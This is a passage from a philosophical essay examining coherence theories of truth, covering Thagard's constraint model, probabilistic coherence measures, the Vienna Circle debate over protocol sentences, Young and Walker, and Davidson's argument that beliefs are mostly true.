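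No division can satisfy all four. Accepting both hypotheses violates the negative constraint, and accepting only one separates the missing silver from one of the hypotheses that explain it. If all the weights are equal, the best possible score is three, and six divisions achieve it:

- Accept everything.
- Accept the window, the glass and the silver.
- Accept the window and the glass.
- Accept the door and the silver.
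- Accept only the door.
- Accept nothing.

A detective would choose the second of these, but it is no more coherent than the other five. Thagard and Verbeurgt note that a coherence theory of truth may have to treat inconsistency more strictly, because two inconsistent propositions cannot both be true. Requiring the negative constraint to be satisfied rules out the first and last divisions, leaving four.

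Unequal weights can break some of these ties, but never all of them. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, part of a textbook on modelling the mind, explain that swapping the accepted elements with the rejected ones leaves coherence unchanged. Elements that were on the same side stay together and elements on opposite sides stay apart, so every constraint that was satisfied before is still satisfied. A person who came to disbelieve everything he now believes, and to believe everything he now disbelieves, would be exactly as coherent as before, even though he would believe that the Moon is made of cheese and that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. On this definition there are always at least two best divisions, because the number of divisions is finite, so at least one must be best, and swapping its two sides gives another that is equally coherent.

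Thagard and Verbeurgt call this a "pure" coherence problem, and they do not think inquirers face such problems. In a "foundational" problem, some elements have to be accepted from the start. In a "discriminating" problem, some elements have an advantage but can still be rejected if they fit badly with the rest. Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence is of the discriminating kind and gives the advantage to reports of observation and experiment.

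In the burglary, suppose that the detective accepts that the glass is broken and the cupboard is empty because he has seen both. If he must also choose between the hypotheses, only the division with the window, the glass and the silver still scores three. The observations break the tie, which the constraints alone could not do, but they do not guarantee a single answer. If the thief might have come through the door and broken the window to mislead the police, the door hypothesis also explains the glass, and the two hypotheses tie again.

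In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) found both problems when he applied the method to real arguments. He used language models to extract propositions from texts and rate how well they fit together, then calculated the most coherent divisions. In one example, from the February 2025 Oval Office meeting of Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the most coherent division split six propositions about ending the war in Ukraine into two groups of three. One group contained propositions in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire, and the other included the claim that a ceasefire without guarantees was meaningless.

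The calculation did not settle which group to accept. Huntsman chose the second group because it included the proposition that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and had broken agreements, which he regarded as an established fact. In a larger example, from Thucydides's debate between Athens and the island of Melos, several splits were equally coherent, so the calculation left open both how to divide the propositions and which side to accept.

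Besides ties, someone using coherence as a test of truth faces the difficulty of finding the most coherent division. A set of 100 propositions has about 1.27 × 10^30 possible divisions, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that no efficient method can always find the best one, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that a large class of hard problems has no efficient solution. One of their methods guarantees a coherence score of at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, but Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that a division with a nearly maximal score may accept quite different propositions from the best one.

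None of this refutes Thagard, because he does not define truth as coherence. He and Verbeurgt argue that a world independent of our minds best explains why scientists can repeat one another's experiments and often get results they did not want. They conclude that truth is correspondence, and that explanatory coherence can lead to it because observation involves causal contact with the world. In *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, Thagard argues that the right kind of explanatory coherence leads to at least approximate truth. A coherentist about truth cannot use this justification for giving observation priority without accepting the correspondence theory.

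### Coherence as probability

Tomoji Shogenji proposed a probabilistic measure of coherence in 1999. For two propositions A and B, it is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

The denominator is the probability that both propositions would be true if they were independent. A score of 1 therefore means neither makes the other more or less likely. A score above 1 means they support each other, and a score below 1 means they conflict.

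Suppose that "he was hanged" and "the register records a hanging" each have a probability of 0.5, and that the probability of both is 0.4. The hanging story then scores 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6. In the rival story, he was not hanged and the register records no hanging. Each of these claims also has a probability of 0.5, and the probability of both is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.4, so the rival story also scores 1.6.

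In this example, A and B have the same probabilities as their negations, separately and together. Any measure that uses only these probabilities, including Shogenji's, must therefore give the two stories the same score.

Now suppose that hangings are rare, so that A and B each have a probability of 0.1, and the probability of both is 0.08. The hanging story scores 0.08 / 0.01 = 8. The rival story has a probability of 0.88 but scores only 0.88 / 0.81, or about 1.09. The hanging story is much more coherent on this measure, although the rival is eleven times as probable.

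This happens because the measure scores agreement higher when it is about something unlikely. If A and B always go together, the score is 1 / P(A), so a story with a probability of one in a thousand scores 1,000. This is a reasonable way to count agreement, since it is more striking when two propositions agree on something surprising. Whether agreement between witnesses makes their story more probable is a separate question that depends on how they came to agree. But a philosopher who defined truth as the highest Shogenji score would often have to call the less probable story true.

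A coherentist could instead use the measure that David Glass and Erik Olsson each proposed in 2002, which divides the probability that both propositions are true by the probability that at least one is. In the example with rare hangings, the hanging story scores about 0.67 and the rival story about 0.96, which reverses their earlier order. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, both stories score about 0.67, so the tie remains. A coherentist who prefers the new measure because it favours more probable stories is also relying on probability to choose the measure.

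The probabilities raise a further problem. If P(A) is the probability that A is true, a definition of truth in terms of P(A) is circular. If P(A) is the share of people in Stubbs's position who were hanged, it depends on facts about the world. The coherentist can avoid both problems by treating P(A) as somebody's degree of belief, but people have different degrees of belief, and on Shogenji's measure these differences can change which story is the most coherent.

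### Why a unique system would not be enough

Stricter relations do remove many systems, and they allow a few fixed propositions to settle many others. Twenty independent propositions have more than a million maximally consistent sets, but if laws ensure that all twenty are true or all twenty are false, only two remain. An inquirer who has some way of finding out whether one of the propositions is true can then settle the other nineteen, which helps to explain why coherence is so useful as a test.

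This does not show that every coherence relation must leave rival systems tied. A coherentist could, for example, add a preference for simple systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two systems might be equally simple, but perhaps a further rule could always break the tie, such as ranking the maximally consistent sets alphabetically.

Such a rule would select the same system whatever had happened to Stubbs. Entailment and simplicity depend only on the content of the propositions, and the content of "Stubbs was hanged" is the same whether or not anyone hanged him. If such relations selected a single system, every truth would be necessary. Blanshard might have accepted this, but anyone who thinks Stubbs could have died differently has to reject it.

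Explanation and probability can vary with the world, because what explains what depends on the laws of nature, and the probability of a hanging depends on how often courts sentence people to death. But then these laws and frequencies help determine which system counts as true, and they are not relations of coherence between its members. A coherentist who wants to keep such facts out of the definition of truth can appeal instead to people's beliefs about them, but must then say whose beliefs count, and why they count when those in a novel don't.

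## Truth as coherence with what people actually believe

Nobody believes that Bishop Stubbs was hanged, so a coherentist can answer Russell by defining truth as coherence with a set of propositions that people believe. The invented evidence in a novel then has no bearing on what is true, however well it fits together. Belief can also decide between systems that are equally consistent, simple and tightly connected.

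This reply took shape in the early 1930s in the Vienna Circle, whose members were arguing about how science rests on observation.

### Neurath's protocol sentences

The Circle had generally adopted Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the most elementary statements are true if they correspond to simple facts, and most members took these statements to be reports of the speaker's own experience. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer (1959), in the introduction to his anthology *Logical Positivism*, explains why some of them gave this up. Nobody else can check a report of someone's private sensations, and it is hard to see how anyone else could even understand it. Hempel (1935) writes in *On the Logical Positivists' Theory of Truth* that Neurath was the first to raise doubts, and that Rudolf Carnap then joined him and made his ideas more precise. They concluded that the reports on which science rests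 must describe public, physical events, as other scientific statements do.

They called these reports protocol sentences. Neurath's example in his essay "Protocol Sentences", which first appeared in 1932–33, has three layers. Otto's protocol at 3:17 records that at 3:16 Otto said to himself that at 3:15 there was a table in the room and Otto perceived it. If Otto was hallucinating, the innermost statement is false, and if he was lying, the statement about what he said to himself is false. In either case, a scientist can keep the whole sentence as a record of Otto's protocol.

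Carnap had written that protocol sentences need no verification. Neurath disagreed, and imagined a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he perceived only a table in the room, and with his right that he perceived only a bird. Science cannot include both sentences, so scientists must be free to discard a protocol sentence. Neurath thought they could also discard one that conflicts with a well-established law. He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea because they have no dry dock where they could take it apart and start again.

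Neurath also described a sorting machine whose gears are the laws and other sentences that scientists already accept. Someone throws in a protocol sentence, and a bell rings if it leads to a contradiction. The scientists must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine. Neurath thought it made no difference whose sentence it was or who did the rebuilding. If scientists accept a new sentence and adjust the system so that it stays consistent, they call the sentence "true".

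The machine makes no comparison between a sentence and a fact. Neurath and Carnap thought such comparisons were metaphysical, which for them meant meaningless. As Ayer reconstructs their reasoning, a comparison would have to be a logical relation, and a statement can have logical relations only to other statements. The second claim is plausible, but the first is not. Someone who checks a reading in a notebook against a thermometer is comparing the reading with something, and it is not obvious that this comparison is a logical relation.

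### Schlick's fairy tale

Neurath's test for statements detects only contradictions, and Schlick's "The Foundation of Knowledge" (1934) attacks it for this. Schlick imagined inventing a grotesque world full of adventures without ever contradicting himself. He could set the story on a distant star, where no observation would conflict with it, but he did not think he needed this precaution. If only compatibility matters, he could just as well demand that everyone else change their descriptions to fit his. They could not object that observation contradicted his story, because on this view an observation report is a sentence they may give up like any other.

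Schlick did not suppose that his opponents believed fairy tales. He thought they had some unstated rule for deciding which sentences to keep. One possibility he considered was to keep the sentences that would require the fewest changes to the rest, and he thought that going along with the majority of investigators would be a rule of this kind. He agreed that people rarely check a fact of geography that many sources report. But he said they trust such reports because they know how people come to make them, and that this is also why the reports are so widely accepted.

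Schlick added that a rule of economy is useless until someone specifies which sentences it covers. If it covers everything ever asserted, it includes jokes and lies. To exclude them, one has to ask where each sentence came from, and Schlick thought that anyone who had answered this question would already have ranked the sentences by how far to trust them. A coherentist who appeals to belief can partly answer this objection, because people do not believe their own jokes and lies. But people do believe their delusions, so belief alone does not separate delusions from careful observations.

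Schlick aimed his last case at majority opinion. He imagined that every book he read and every teacher he heard agreed perfectly, and that together they contradicted much of what he observed. By the coherentist's rule, he should give up his observations, since the statements against them vastly outnumber them. Schlick said he would never do so. He would regard everyone else as "dreaming fools", or say that they lived in a different world.

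Neurath had already written that people hold on to their own protocol sentences more stubbornly than to other people's, but he considered this a historical accident of no real significance. Schlick's case does not settle the disagreement, because a man with a persistent hallucination would hold on to his own sentences just as firmly. But it does show that, under the majority rule, a lone observer who contradicts everyone else could not be right.

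### Hempel and the scientists of our culture

Hempel agreed with Schlick that logic cannot pick out the true system. In 1935 he answered that a historical fact does, because the protocol sentences we call true are the ones "actually adopted by the scientists of our culture circle". This rules out the fairy tale, since no scientist has adopted protocols about Schlick's distant star.

Ayer's essay "Verification and Experience", from a year or two later, finds much the same answer in Carnap. Only a small minority of people produce inconvenient protocol sentences, and the rest classify them as bad observers, liars or, in extreme cases, mad. It is a matter of luck that most people agree, since everyone's protocols might have diverged too much to support more than a meagre common science.

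Ayer called the answer ingenious and made two objections to it. The first is that we trust scientists partly because we think they report their observations accurately. If calling their reports accurate means only that scientists make them, this reason is circular. The second is that we have to rely on experience to find out which system the scientists have adopted, since we do so by reading their papers and listening to them. Ayer thought that once a coherentist allows this appeal to experience, there is no reason to bring in the scientists. If we can learn from experience that chemists accept a statement about copper, we can presumably also learn something about copper from experience.

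Both objections apply most directly to a test of truth, and Ayer says that he is discussing how people determine truth rather than how to define it. A philosopher who defines truth as agreement with what scientists adopt can accept that people learn what scientists adopt by experience, like anything else. But the philosopher still has to explain why scientists' sentences, and not astrologers', should define truth, and can no longer give the obvious explanation that scientists are better at finding out how things are.

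In 1936 Hempel tried to avoid appealing to a historical fact. He proposed saying instead that the protocol sentences adopted in our science confirm the further statement that the great majority of trained scientific observers in practice adopt exactly one of the many imaginable consistent sets. The fact of adoption then appears as one more sentence inside the system.

Ayer replied that the phrase "adopted in our science" can be understood in two ways. It may be a mere label for a certain list of sentences, whether or not anyone has adopted them. Or it may mean that scientists have in fact adopted them, in which case Hempel is relying on the historical fact after all. Ayer compared the move from the label to the fact with the ontological argument's move from the definition of "God" to God's existence. He added that many incompatible systems might each contain the statement that it is the only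 one contemporary scientists accept, along with protocol sentences to support that statement. This is the most damaging point in the exchange, and it applies to definitions of truth as well as to tests.

Russell's criticism of what he calls "social empiricism" in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) raises a further difficulty for the appeal to what scientists adopt. Someone who has never sailed through the Straits of Magellan believes in them partly because other people once saw them, but what those people saw is not among his premises. He has to infer from books and conversation that anyone saw the straits, and testimony and memory are sometimes wrong. Russell complained that social empiricists skip this problem by starting from other people's observations. Hempel's culture circle is open to the same complaint, since no individual can begin from what scientists in general accept.

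Russell also wrote that philosophers seem to forget that the purpose of words is to deal with things other than words. A man who orders dinner wants food, not for his words to fit into a system with other words. This is a fair reminder of how odd it would be to talk only about sentences, but it does not refute coherentism, because a coherentist can agree that the diner wants soup and still ask what makes "the soup has arrived" true.

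By the time Russell's book appeared, Neurath had lost Carnap's support on the question. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to describe the relation between sentences and what they are about without paradox, and Ayer reports that this persuaded Carnap to abandon the coherence theory. At a congress in Paris in 1935, Carnap sided with Tarski against Neurath.

### Young's theory and its price

James Young revived the appeal to belief in 1995 and defended it again in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his specified set as the largest consistent set of propositions that actual people currently believe. Young gives scientists no special status, so he does not have to explain why we should trust them.

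People contradict one another, so this theory has to use a largest consistent set of their beliefs, and there can be more than one. Suppose the only beliefs in the world are p, not-p and q. Then {p, q} and {not-p, q} are both largest consistent sets. If a proposition must cohere with both sets to be true, neither p nor not-p is true. If cohering with one is enough, both are true. Restricting the theory to actual beliefs therefore rules out fictions, but it does not guarantee a single system.

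Size is also a strange way to choose between people who disagree. One man might work out a hundred consistent propositions about a hollow Earth, while everyone else holds only ten propositions that conflict with his. If size is the number of propositions, the largest consistent set would include the man's hundred and leave out the ten. A coherentist could instead count believers, or give more weight to firm beliefs or reports of observation. But the coherentist needs a reason to prefer one of these methods, and cannot say that it selects the beliefs more likely to match the facts.

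Even if there is a single largest set, it leaves many questions open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on November 17th, 1807". Nothing that anyone believes supports this number or any other. Young therefore has to reject bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false. This has a peculiar result. People do believe that Austen wrote some definite number of sentences that day, even if it was zero, so the theory makes that general claim true although no claim that gives a particular number is true.

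The coherentist also has to reject what the encyclopedia calls the principle of transcendence, that a proposition may be true even though nobody can know it. If truth is coherence with a set of beliefs, people can in principle recognise it wherever it exists. The encyclopedia says that critics beg the question if they simply insist that some truths lie beyond all belief, since the coherentist denies this. Critics have to answer his argument that people can give a sentence meaning only by asserting it under conditions they can recognise.

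That is a reasonable reply to a critic who offers only the principle, but the theory has consequences that many people would count as evidence against the argument behind it. Suppose a single letter records what Austen ate one morning. Its readers believe it, and the proposition about her breakfast is true. Then the letter burns, the readers die, and nobody has any belief that bears on the matter. The theory refers to current beliefs, so it implies that the proposition stops being true, although nothing about the breakfast has changed.

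Colin McGinn objected in 2002 that such theories lead to idealism. "Snow falls from the sky" is true if and only if snow falls from the sky. If the sentence is also true if and only if it coheres with people's beliefs, then snow falls from the sky if and only if the sentence coheres with people's beliefs. McGinn concluded that, on these theories, snow could not fall unless people had suitable beliefs.

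The encyclopedia answers that "if and only if" does not mean "because". The coherentist does not say that beliefs make the snow fall, or that falling snow makes the sentence true. He can add that people now believe snow fell long before there were people, so the proposition that it did is true on his theory. McGinn's example is therefore less damaging than it looks. The equivalence he relied on, between a proposition and the claim that it is true, causes more trouble when the proposition is about belief.

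### Walker's regress

Ralph Walker pressed this difficulty in a 1989 book. Woleński reports that Walker divides coherence theories into pure ones, in which coherence is the only criterion of truth, and mixed ones, which combine coherence with something else, usually a privileged class of statements. Hempel's appeal to what scientists accept is an example of a mixed theory. On one reading, Walker is asking whether a coherence theory that appeals to belief can remain pure.

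A coherentist who prefers system S because people believe it is committed to the truth of "S is believed". On his own theory, this proposition must be true because it coheres with a set that people believe, not simply because people believe S. If he explains this by saying that people also believe that S is believed, the same question arises about what makes that further claim true, and so on without end.

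This kind of regress is not always harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the correspondence theory produces one too. If a proposition is true when it corresponds to certain conditions, then the proposition that it corresponds to them is true when it corresponds to further conditions, and so on. The first proposition can be true without anyone completing this series. Both theories are meant to cover every proposition, including propositions about truth, so one should expect an endless series.

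Ayer anticipated the serious part of Walker's argument. A system in which Austen was hanged can also contain "people believe that Austen was hanged", "people believe that people believe it", and so on without end. This system supports the proposition that people believe it as well as S supports the same proposition about itself. If being believed depends only on which propositions fit together, S has no advantage over the invented system.

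S has an advantage because people actually believe it. A coherentist who says so seems to admit that at least one proposition, that people believe S, is true because of a fact and not because of its relation to other propositions.

Young denies that he has admitted this. As the encyclopedia presents his reply, he distinguishes the existence of a fact from the conditions under which a proposition is true. There is an objective fact about which set people believe, and the coherence theory is consistent with it. That fact determines which set is the specified one, but "S is believed", like any other proposition, is true when it coheres with that set.

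This reply is consistent, and it answers the charge that a coherentist cannot mention facts about belief. But it becomes awkward when something is a fact and yet not true on the theory. Suppose S is the largest consistent set of propositions that people currently believe. Nobody has listed everyone's beliefs and compared the consistent sets among them, so S may well contain nothing that supports the proposition that S is the largest such set. If so, that proposition is not true on Young's theory. Yet the theory makes truth depend on S only because S is the largest such set. Young would have to say that S is the largest set but that it is not true that S is the largest set.

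He could say this if he gave up the equivalence between a proposition and the claim that it is true. That would be a major concession, since most theories of truth accept the equivalence and the encyclopedia's answer to McGinn does not reject it. It would also weaken the case against transcendence, because he would be accepting a fact that goes beyond what people believe while denying that truth can do so.

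The alternative is a mixed theory in which propositions about what people believe are true because of the facts, while all other propositions are true because they cohere with those beliefs. This stops the regress and excludes the self-supporting fiction. But it is hard to defend as a general theory, because if the fact that a historian believes something about Stubbs can make a proposition true, it is unclear why a fact about Stubbs cannot.

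In a 1995 critical study of Walker's book, Crispin Wright takes the difficulty about belief seriously but doubts Walker's wider claim that coherentism is also implicit in the views of Michael Dummett and Hilary Putnam, who tied truth to what people can establish. If Wright is correct, Walker's argument counts against those who define truth as coherence with a believed set, but not necessarily against everyone who ties truth to what people can establish.

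### When two communities disagree

Fictions are the easy case for someone who appeals to belief. Suppose instead that one community believes the Earth is about 6,000 years old and that a great flood left the fossils, while another believes it is about 4.5 billion years old and that the fossils built up slowly. Suppose each has made its beliefs consistent and has an explanation for all the evidence the other offers. Both communities look at the same rocks, so requiring a system to draw on observation may not be enough to separate them. People sincerely believe both systems, unlike Schlick's invented story.

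Hempel's answer depends on the word "our". If "our" refers to whoever is speaking, members of each community can use it to call their own system true. If it always refers to the scientists of Hempel's culture, the answer selects one system, but the other community can ask why the definition should mention those scientists and not its own. Hempel could reply that his culture's scientists have better methods, but then he would need to explain "better" without saying that the methods are more likely to reveal the age of the Earth.

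Young's definition is based on the largest consistent set of beliefs drawn from everyone's beliefs combined. If size is measured by the number of propositions, the age of the Earth may depend on which of two communities has worked out its doctrine in more detail. If their systems are the same size, Young could count as true only what coheres with both. Then neither community's age for the Earth would be true, and any group could stop an established claim from being true by building a large enough system that contradicts it.

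A relativist would accept both systems and say that the Earth is 6,000 years old relative to one set of beliefs and 4.5 billion years old relative to the other. This is less trivial than making truth relative to any consistent system, because people believe only a few of the many possible systems. But it misdescribes the dispute. If each community means only that a claim coheres with its own beliefs, both are right and they do not contradict each other, yet they think they are disagreeing about one planet. The relativist also has to decide how small a community may be, since Schlick's lone observer could claim to be a community of one.

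Wright has since argued that the relativist does not escape Walker's problem either. Suppose a Martian receives complete statements of two coherent systems, each including the claim that most humans believe that system. The Martian cannot tell from their coherence which one humans believe. The relativist may say that the answer depends on what coheres with the Martian's own beliefs. But this requires a fact about what the Martian believes, which is the kind of fact the relativist was trying to explain.

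Some philosophers would keep the appeal to belief for a limited subject such as ethics. W. V. Quine thought that scientists can test their claims against "the independent course of observable nature", whereas people can test moral claims only against their moral standards. He concluded that a coherence theory is "the lot of ethics", and Dale Dorsey defended such a theory in 2006. Coherentists about ethics alone can allow that plain facts make propositions about belief true, so they avoid Walker's regress. They still face the objection that two societies could have coherent but incompatible moral systems. They could accept relativism, which is at least a familiar position in ethics, but someone who thinks that one of the societies is wrong about slavery will not want to.

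All these difficulties arise only if whole communities can hold coherent systems that are largely false. Donald Davidson denied that they can, arguing that nobody could identify a community's beliefs without finding most of them true.

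## Davidson's argument that beliefs are mostly true

The American philosopher Donald Davidson set out this argument in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983). He reprinted the paper unchanged in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), though he said he had written nothing he would more like to rewrite.

Davidson agrees with Russell about sentences, and accepts that there are endless maximally consistent descriptions of worlds other than ours. But his own claim is about beliefs, which he takes to be states of people with desires, intentions and sense organs, whose surroundings cause much of what they believe. Although countless sets of sentences are consistent but false, it does not follow that anyone could believe one of those sets and nothing else.

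Like Hempel and Young, Davidson restricts coherence to sets of beliefs, but he does not use this restriction to define truth. He thinks truth is too basic a concept to define. Whether "grass is green" is true depends on what the words mean and what grass is like. Russell's argument against defining truth as coherence therefore does not apply to him. Davidson claims that most of the beliefs in a coherent total set are true. He admits that there is no useful way to count beliefs, so he prefers to say that there is a presumption in favour of any belief that coheres with a significant mass of others.

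Davidson needs an argument that beliefs are mostly true because he thinks that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. Someone who sees a green light flash has a sensation, which causes him to believe that a green light is flashing. Davidson thinks the sensation cannot also justify the belief, because sensations have no logical relations to beliefs. If we treat the sensation as a message about the light, we need a reason to trust the message. A moderate foundationalist would reply that the sensation can justify the belief without being a message. But anyone who agrees with Davidson has to answer a sceptic who asks why a person's beliefs could not cohere and still all be false. More evidence would only add more beliefs, so Davidson looks for an answer in what it takes to have a belief at all.

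### How an interpreter finds out what someone believes

Davidson asks how an interpreter could understand a speaker without knowing anything in advance about the speaker's language or beliefs. He calls this radical interpretation and takes the main idea from Quine. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts, and in what circumstances. Suppose the speaker accepts "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The sentence might mean "there's a rabbit", in which case he is right each time, or it might mean "there's a fox", in which case he mistakes every rabbit for a fox. His behaviour depends on both what he means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither.

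The interpreter solves the problem by following what Quine and Davidson call the principle of charity and interpreting the speaker as mostly right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this principle into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. She follows the principle of coherence by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are more or less consistent, and so finds her own basic logic in what he says. She follows the principle of correspondence by assuming that when he regularly accepts a sentence in circumstances she can recognise, those circumstances make the sentence true. If he regularly accepts "Gavagai" when a rabbit is present, she takes it to mean "there's a rabbit". She works out what sentences about less visible matters mean from the words they share with simpler sentences, and from how the speaker's confidence in one sentence changes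 with his confidence in others.

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity can still find mistakes. If a speaker who uses "Gavagai" for rabbits says it once when a hare passes at dusk, she can explain his error by the poor light and his true beliefs about what rabbits look like. But if she supposed that he was wrong every time, she would have no reason to think that the word was about rabbits at all. Davidson concludes that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it, so beliefs that were wrong on a large enough scale would have no subject matter to be wrong about.

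Davidson also thinks that believers can apply this argument to their own beliefs. Anyone who wonders whether their beliefs are true must know what a belief is, and Davidson thinks they need only reflect on this to see that most of their basic beliefs are true.

In "Empirical Content" (1982), Davidson applied similar reasoning to the Vienna Circle. Hempel had called it fortunate that scientists' protocol sentences agree well enough to support a single science. Davidson found it odd to attribute this agreement to luck. It would be mysterious if people first learned what their sentences meant and then needed separate training to say true things with them. Children learn what "black" means when others get them to accept sentences about black things when black things are present. Anyone who has learned the language therefore already agrees with other speakers about much of what they can all plainly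 see.

### Reading the Stubbs story as a set of beliefs

An interpreter might try to read the story of Stubbs's hanging as everything that a man called Edwin believes. In the story, Stubbs killed someone, a court convicted him, and the prison register records his execution. The interpreter has to work out what Edwin means by "hanged" from how he uses the word, and can't assume that it means hanged.

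Suppose Edwin says "rain" when it rains, "book" when someone hands him a book, and "hanged" when he sees a picture of a man on a gallows. An interpreter can then take his sentence "Stubbs was hanged" to mean that Stubbs was hanged, and conclude that he is mistaken about Stubbs. But to do so she must credit him with many true beliefs about rain, books and gallows, so the story about Stubbs is not all that he believes.

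She could try to get rid of the true beliefs by supposing that Edwin is wrong about everything else as well. Suppose that whenever someone shows him a baptism in the parish register, he points to the entry and says "hanged". It would be more sensible to conclude that "hanged" is his word for "baptised" than that he mistakes every baptism for an execution, and then what he says about Stubbs is true.

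Edwin's words might also have no regular connection to anything he sees or does. He recites the story fluently, but he would recite it the same way to a bishop, a hangman or an empty room. The interpreter then has no more reason to think that he is talking about a bishop than about anything else. Davidson would say that Edwin is producing sentences but that nothing makes them express beliefs.

This explains why novels seem to provide rival systems so easily. The sentences of a novel already have meanings, because its author and readers use the same words to talk about real bishops and ropes. Without any of the true beliefs behind those ordinary uses, the novel would describe nothing, not even a false world in which Stubbs was hanged.

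### The omniscient interpreter

An interpreter who uses charity finds the speaker, Edwin, mostly right by her own standards, but her standards may be wrong. If they both believe that the Sun goes round the Earth, she will count his belief as true. Davidson accepts that people often understand one another on the basis of shared mistakes, but denies that this could be the general rule. He imagines an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would cause Edwin to accept any sentence. Using the same method, this interpreter would find Edwin mostly right by her own standards, which are correct. She could also interpret the ordinary interpreter, with the same result, so Edwin and the ordinary interpreter cannot share errors about nearly everything.

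The obvious objection is that no omniscient interpreter exists. Davidson has shown at most that Edwin would be mostly right if such a person interpreted him. This applies to the actual Edwin only if his beliefs would be the same whether or not she was there. Davidson could meet this objection by stipulating that she watches from a distance and never affects him. She would then be interpreting the beliefs Edwin actually has.

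It is harder to explain why an omniscient interpreter would need charity. An ordinary interpreter relies on it because she has too little evidence. If the content of Edwin's beliefs did not depend on what causes him to accept sentences, an omniscient interpreter who used charity might credit him with true beliefs when his real ones were false. Davidson rules this out with an earlier premise, that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a person means and believes. The argument depends almost entirely on that premise, and anyone who doubts it can conclude nothing about actual beliefs from what an omniscient interpreter would attribute to someone.

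*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes the step in Davidson's argument that needs defending. An interpreter must often take a person's beliefs to be about whatever the interpreter thinks causes them, and Davidson concludes that the most basic beliefs really are about their causes. A historian may have to assume that a chronicle is mostly reliable because it is the only source for a war, but the chronicle may still be wrong. Davidson's step is better than the historian's only if beliefs, unlike wars, cannot have features that every well-informed investigator would miss. This is plausible for the meanings of words, since children have to learn them from what other people do and say. But a philosopher who thinks that conscious experience or the state of the brain fixes what a person believes has no reason to accept it for beliefs.

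### Triangulation

Even if beliefs are about their causes, each belief has many causes. When Edwin sees a rabbit, the causes of his belief that there is a rabbit include the rabbit, its parents, the sunshine, the light that reaches his eyes and the signals in his nerves. In 1983 Davidson said that the relevant cause was the external object, whereas Quine tied meaning to the stimulation of the senses. Davidson thought that Quine's choice invited scepticism, because the same stimulation could occur in a very different world. This is a reason to want the rabbit to be the relevant cause, but it does not explain what makes it the relevant cause.

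In his later papers, Davidson argues that it takes two people to settle which cause a belief is about. In "The Emergence of Thought", a talk from 1993, he describes a triangle in which two creatures respond to each other and to the same thing in the world. When Edwin and a companion see a rabbit, each person's nerve signals affect only that person, but both respond to the rabbit. If we trace the causes back from each person, the two lines meet at the rabbit. Davidson called this triangulation. It also helps to explain how people acquire the idea of a mistake, since each comes to expect a rabbit when the other reacts in a certain way, and sometimes there isn't one.

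Davidson holds that triangulation is not enough for thought. He mentions monkeys that give different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys that respond to the calls by climbing, running or hiding. He does not think that these monkeys have beliefs, because he thinks that belief requires language. He also does not think that agreement makes a belief true.

The triangulation metaphor is inexact because it doesn't settle which shared cause a thought is about. If two people watch a rabbit on television, their lines meet at the screen before they meet at the rabbit, yet both people are thinking about the rabbit. Something else must select the right cause, perhaps how they use the word "rabbit" on other occasions.

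### The brain in the vat

Philosophers often illustrate scepticism with a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat while a computer sends it the signals a body would normally send. If a brain has always lived like this, Davidson's argument implies that most of its beliefs are true. States of the computer regularly cause the brain to have the thought it would express by "there's a rabbit", so that thought is about those states and not about animals.

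This is an uncomfortable way to defeat the sceptic. A person who fears that she is such a brain wants to know whether there are rabbits, and Davidson tells her that her beliefs are mostly true either way. She may well feel she no longer knows what she believes. Davidson replied in other papers that people can know their own thoughts without knowing all the outside facts that give those thoughts their content. Even if he is right, this does not settle which kind of world she lives in.

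The argument works less well for a brain that was put in a vat recently. Suppose scientists put a woman's brain in a vat last night, after she had lived an ordinary life for forty years. This morning she thinks it is raining, she is standing at the window, and a rabbit is on the lawn. She learned the words for these things from real rain and rabbits, so her thoughts are still about rain and rabbits, and all three are false.

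Davidson could point out that she still has a great many true beliefs. She knows where she grew up, what rabbits eat and that Charles I was executed, so the case is consistent with his claim that beliefs are mostly true. But she can be wrong about everything she now seems to see, and these false beliefs cohere with her other beliefs just as well as the true beliefs of a woman really at the window would. After a year in the vat, she may also have many false beliefs about her job, her friends and the news. Her words may eventually come to refer to states of the computer, which would make many of her new beliefs true, but Davidson's argument doesn't determine when this would happen. Until it does, her recent beliefs form a large, coherent and almost entirely false system.

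### Which beliefs are the true ones?

The vat is an extreme case of a limitation that Davidson's argument also has in ordinary cases. Edwin may be right about rain, books and gallows but falsely believe that Stubbs was hanged. His neighbour may agree with him about everything except Stubbs's death and whatever bears on it. Both sets of beliefs can be coherent and mostly true, although they contradict each other. Davidson knew that his argument allowed this, and insisted that any single belief may be false. He has therefore shown only that rival systems of belief must have a great deal in common.

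The same is true of the two communities that disagree about the age of the Earth. To understand each other, they have to agree about what rocks, bones and rivers are, and about many particular examples. This agreement is enough to show that they are talking about the same planet, but not how old it is. Charity is weakest where people tend to disagree most, because an interpreter cannot easily observe what causes someone to accept a sentence about the distant past, God or subatomic particles.

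Davidson's presumption in favour of coherent beliefs does not help much here, since Edwin and his neighbour can each claim it for their beliefs about Stubbs. Choosing between their beliefs requires a further argument, such as BonJour's appeal to systems that stay coherent over a long period while taking in new observations.

### Davidson's regrets

In "Afterthoughts", written in 1987, Davidson said he regretted calling his view a coherence theory. In 1983, he had agreed with the philosopher Richard Rorty that he would stop calling it a coherence theory or a correspondence theory if Rorty gave up the pragmatist theory of truth.

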